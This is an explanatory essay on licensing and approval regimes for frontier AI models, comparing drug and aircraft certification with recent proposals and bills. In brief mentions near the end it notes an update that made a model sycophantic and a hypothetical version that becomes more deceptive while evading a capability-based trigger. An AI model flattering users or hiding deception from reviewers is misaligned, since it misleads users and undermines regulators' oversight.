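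Testing a general model alone can be a poor guide to what happens when people use it. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Three language models, including GPT-4o, named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when tested alone. People using the same models named one in less than 35% of cases, no better than people who used any source they liked, such as a web search. Users often left out important details or misunderstood the answers. These models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions, but a test without users would not show whether they do.

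### Where approval regulation fits badly

Carpenter and Ezell attribute part of the strength of drug approval to the incentives it gives firms. A regulator usually wants more evidence than a firm would need to convince itself, so the power to refuse approval makes the firm test more. The firm also expects to bring new drugs to the same agency for years, which gives it a reason to behave well. Frontier AI developers would have this reason too, since they depend on regularly releasing new models.

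The first difficulty is defining the product, which may be modified after approval. For frontier models, approval at the point of sale may also come too late, because someone can steal and use a model that its developer never released, whereas a drug that fails its trials does no harm sitting on a shelf.

A second difficulty is deep uncertainty about harms. Regulators sometimes know what could go wrong but not how likely it is, and with AI they may not even be able to list the possibilities. Carpenter and Ezell compare tests in which people try to provoke bad behavior from a model with the stress tests that banks underwent before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. But they also warn against imposing the strictest rule whenever someone can imagine an apocalyptic outcome.

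A model's risks can also spread beyond its users and across borders. A badly tested drug sold in one country mostly harms patients there, but a model released under weak rules could harm people anywhere. Common international standards would therefore matter more for models than for drugs.

Many parties help develop a model. The company that deploys it may change its risks considerably, yet lack the expertise and access to test it properly. Oversight on the scale of banking would be expensive, since US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in May 2022.

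Carpenter and Ezell still think approval could become workable. Training a frontier model costs so much that only a few companies may be able to do it, and the companies that supply the computing power could detect large training runs. Regulators could learn what to measure from lighter rules, such as registration and incident reporting. Weaker rules also don't always prevail over stricter ones. European drug regulators were once more lenient than the FDA but moved toward its standards. The danger of learning gradually is that regulators' first lesson could come from a catastrophe.

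Incidents since 2024, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, have given regulators better examples of what can go wrong. But these few incidents provide far less evidence than the decades of liver measurements used in drug decisions.

### An approval process based on aircraft

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed approval system for frontier models. The system is based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft, and it starts before the model exists.

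1. A developer that plans to train a model above a large compute threshold applies for permission. It describes the model and the timetable, estimates how capabilities will develop, and shows that agreed safety and security measures are in place.
2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
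3. After training, the developer runs the experiments, and the regulator checks the results against the requirements.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card that states the conditions of lawful release and the safety measures that must continue afterwards.

The table tests this process against Carpenter and Ezell's objections.

| Objection | The proposal's answer | How well it works |
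|---|---|---|
| The product is hard to define | A compute threshold, and conditions on the deployment card | Well for a new model, but fine-tuning can change a model with far less computation |
| Some harms are unknown | Requirements written for each model, with experiments for each | Partly, since people can list only the harms they have thought of |
| Risks spread beyond the user | Security and safety measures from before training | Well against theft, but not against a model from a country without such rules |
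| Many parties are involved | Tracking of computing power, protection for whistleblowers, and duties after release | Better for the original developer than for companies that adapt the model |

*Certified Safe* acknowledges the difficulties in the second row, listing a complete set of requirements and the design of reliable experiments among its five main challenges. The others are secret deployment (including inside the company), a threshold that may catch harmless models, and the burden on American innovation. It recommends starting immediately on better tests, release requirements and ways to detect large training runs. Its estimates of how capabilities will develop could be useful even without a license, because a regulator has a reason to stop training before anyone uses the model if a half-trained version is already much more capable than the developer predicted.

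The proposal cites, as evidence for the FAA's approach, the fact that only two people had died in American commercial aviation since 2010. In January 2025, after the proposal was published, an army helicopter hit an airliner near Washington and 67 people died, though the airliner's certification did not cause the collision.

Boeing's 737 MAX is more relevant because it was an update. The FAA certified it in 2017 as a variant of a design from the 1960s. Boeing had added software that could push the plane's nose down. During development, Boeing increased how far the software could move part of the tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. Two crashes abroad in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Even a regulator with a demanding process for new products can miss an important change if it relies on the maker's description of an update.

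### The dispute over licensing

In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, called for an approval system for AI like the FDA's, as Shibu reported in *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026). According to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he wants developers to prove that models are safe before release, with independent evaluation, instead of releasing them and waiting for problems. He does not want AI to stop, but he thinks governments may have only a year or two to prepare.

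Hinton said that satisfying the FDA about a new drug costs around a billion dollars and that AI should face at least that kind of requirement, according to IT之家's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). A leading developer could afford this for an occasional new model. But OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, and approving them all at that price would have cost $5 billion. It is unclear from the comparison with drugs which of these updates would have counted as new products.

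Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers to compare AI with aircraft. In 2023 and 2024, he thought the risks were too unclear for detailed rules and favored transparency. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) argues that the cyberattack abilities of Claude Mythos Preview have now made the risks clear enough. He wants qualified third parties to carry out mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and he wants the government to have the power to block or reverse releases. In the same essay, he asks drug regulators to accept more AI simulation in place of slow experiments, because he expects AI to produce better drugs, and more of them than the present system can handle.

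The detailed proposal is less like drug approval than the essay suggests, because a company could sell a model without outside approval. Anthropic (2026) proposes requiring covered developers to publish a risk report at least every six months and to hire an independent evaluator to publish a review of it. If the reports were missing, the evaluator was unqualified or lacked access, or the risk assessment or evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, a government agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. Under one option, the agency would have to go to court first, and under another it could not act on its own assessment of the risk.

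A developer would also publish a new system card when it released a model that was materially more capable in one of the four risk areas, or that had materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. This is better than a trigger based only on capability, but it could still miss a version whose only change was that it was more deceptive, at least until the next risk report.

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body based on FINRA, which stockbrokers fund and which oversees them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Independent technical experts would review AI models with federal oversight, and the industry would supply the money and computing power. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, at first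 voluntarily and later as a condition of selling in the United States. 杨's *报道：美国考虑设立独立AI监管机构，对顶级AI模型进行安全审查* reports that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the idea. Technology executives had complained that the government's own restrictions on releases were inconsistent.

The Council on Foreign Relations article compares industry funding to the system before 2008, in which banks paid the agencies that rated their securities. It recommends that no industry money fund the writing of safety standards. It also points out that a one-time certificate fails for a system that changes between measurements. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us...*, accepts a narrow role for self-regulation, but not as a replacement for public oversight. The Trump administration considered a similar body, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*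 reports that its draft order made little headway.

Opponents of licensing worry that it would delay useful products to meet vague standards. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, would rather apply existing laws to AI in each industry, and asks who would decide that a model was safe enough to help build its successor. Regulating each industry suits a hospital's diagnostic software but leaves gaps where a dangerous use belongs to no industry, as when a hobbyist asks for help with a virus.

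The other worry is that strict rules would protect the companies already in the lead. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would face this accusation over Amodei's proposal. The proposal partly addresses this by covering only developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. This would exempt small companies, even one with a dangerous model. That exemption becomes harder to defend as training gets cheaper, and Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capability may eventually make sense.

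Congress now has bills that would put these ideas into practice. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who tests | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Every advanced model needs approval before release |
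| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, with tests before internal use as well as release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to drug licensing. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, partly because the regulator could limit how fast a company's models improve. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which is a long time in this industry, though hiring evaluators and writing standards would probably take much of that time.

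### Approving a product, a use, a developer or a safety process

The proposals differ in what they would have a regulator approve, and this largely determines how they cope with updates.

| What the regulator approves | Example | What an update requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A product | A new drug, or a model under the MONITOR Act | A new review if the change is significant | Reviews are slow, and someone has to judge significance |
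| A use | Semaglutide for weight loss | New evidence for each approved use that the update affects | Users of a general model choose their own uses |
| A developer | A license for a company with a good record | Nothing, while the license lasts | A good record says little about an unusual new model |
| A safety process | Rules for testing, release and withdrawal | The developer follows the process again | A company can follow it and still release a harmful model |

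In 2017 the FDA chose nine companies, including Apple and Samsung, for a pilot program that would assess the quality of a software maker and then let its products reach the market with less review. The agency ended the pilot in 2022 and concluded that such a system would need a new law. Licensing developers also makes it hard to respond to one bad update, because suspending the whole company may be too harsh and a warning too mild.

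Approving a safety process works best for products that are updated often. The regulator reviews the process once and then inspects how the company applies it, so the number of inspections does not have to rise with the number of updates. This resembles a change control plan, except that the company does not have to predict every change. The process could require the company to compare each update with a fixed safety standard, limit false approvals over the whole series of updates, and keep a working older version to restore.

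Testing a random sample of updates is better at finding a bad development process than a single bad update. Suppose a developer makes 25 updates in a year and the regulator thoroughly tests five, chosen at random. If only one update is harmful, the regulator has a 20% chance of testing it. If five are harmful, the chance of testing at least one is about 71%. The regulator would probably notice a careless developer within a year or two, but users would still depend mainly on the developer for the safety of any single update.

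Approving a product for a stated use works best where a professional or institution controls that use. A hospital can refuse to let an updated model read scans until somebody has tested it on scans, but nobody can do the same for a person asking a chatbot about chest pain. Testing before release also has limits. OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o and the results looked good, but the update turned out to be sycophantic. A safety process therefore needs outcomes that a regulator can check, as well as a record that the company took every step. A separate approval before release is easier to justify, despite the delay, for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because one failure may be too many.
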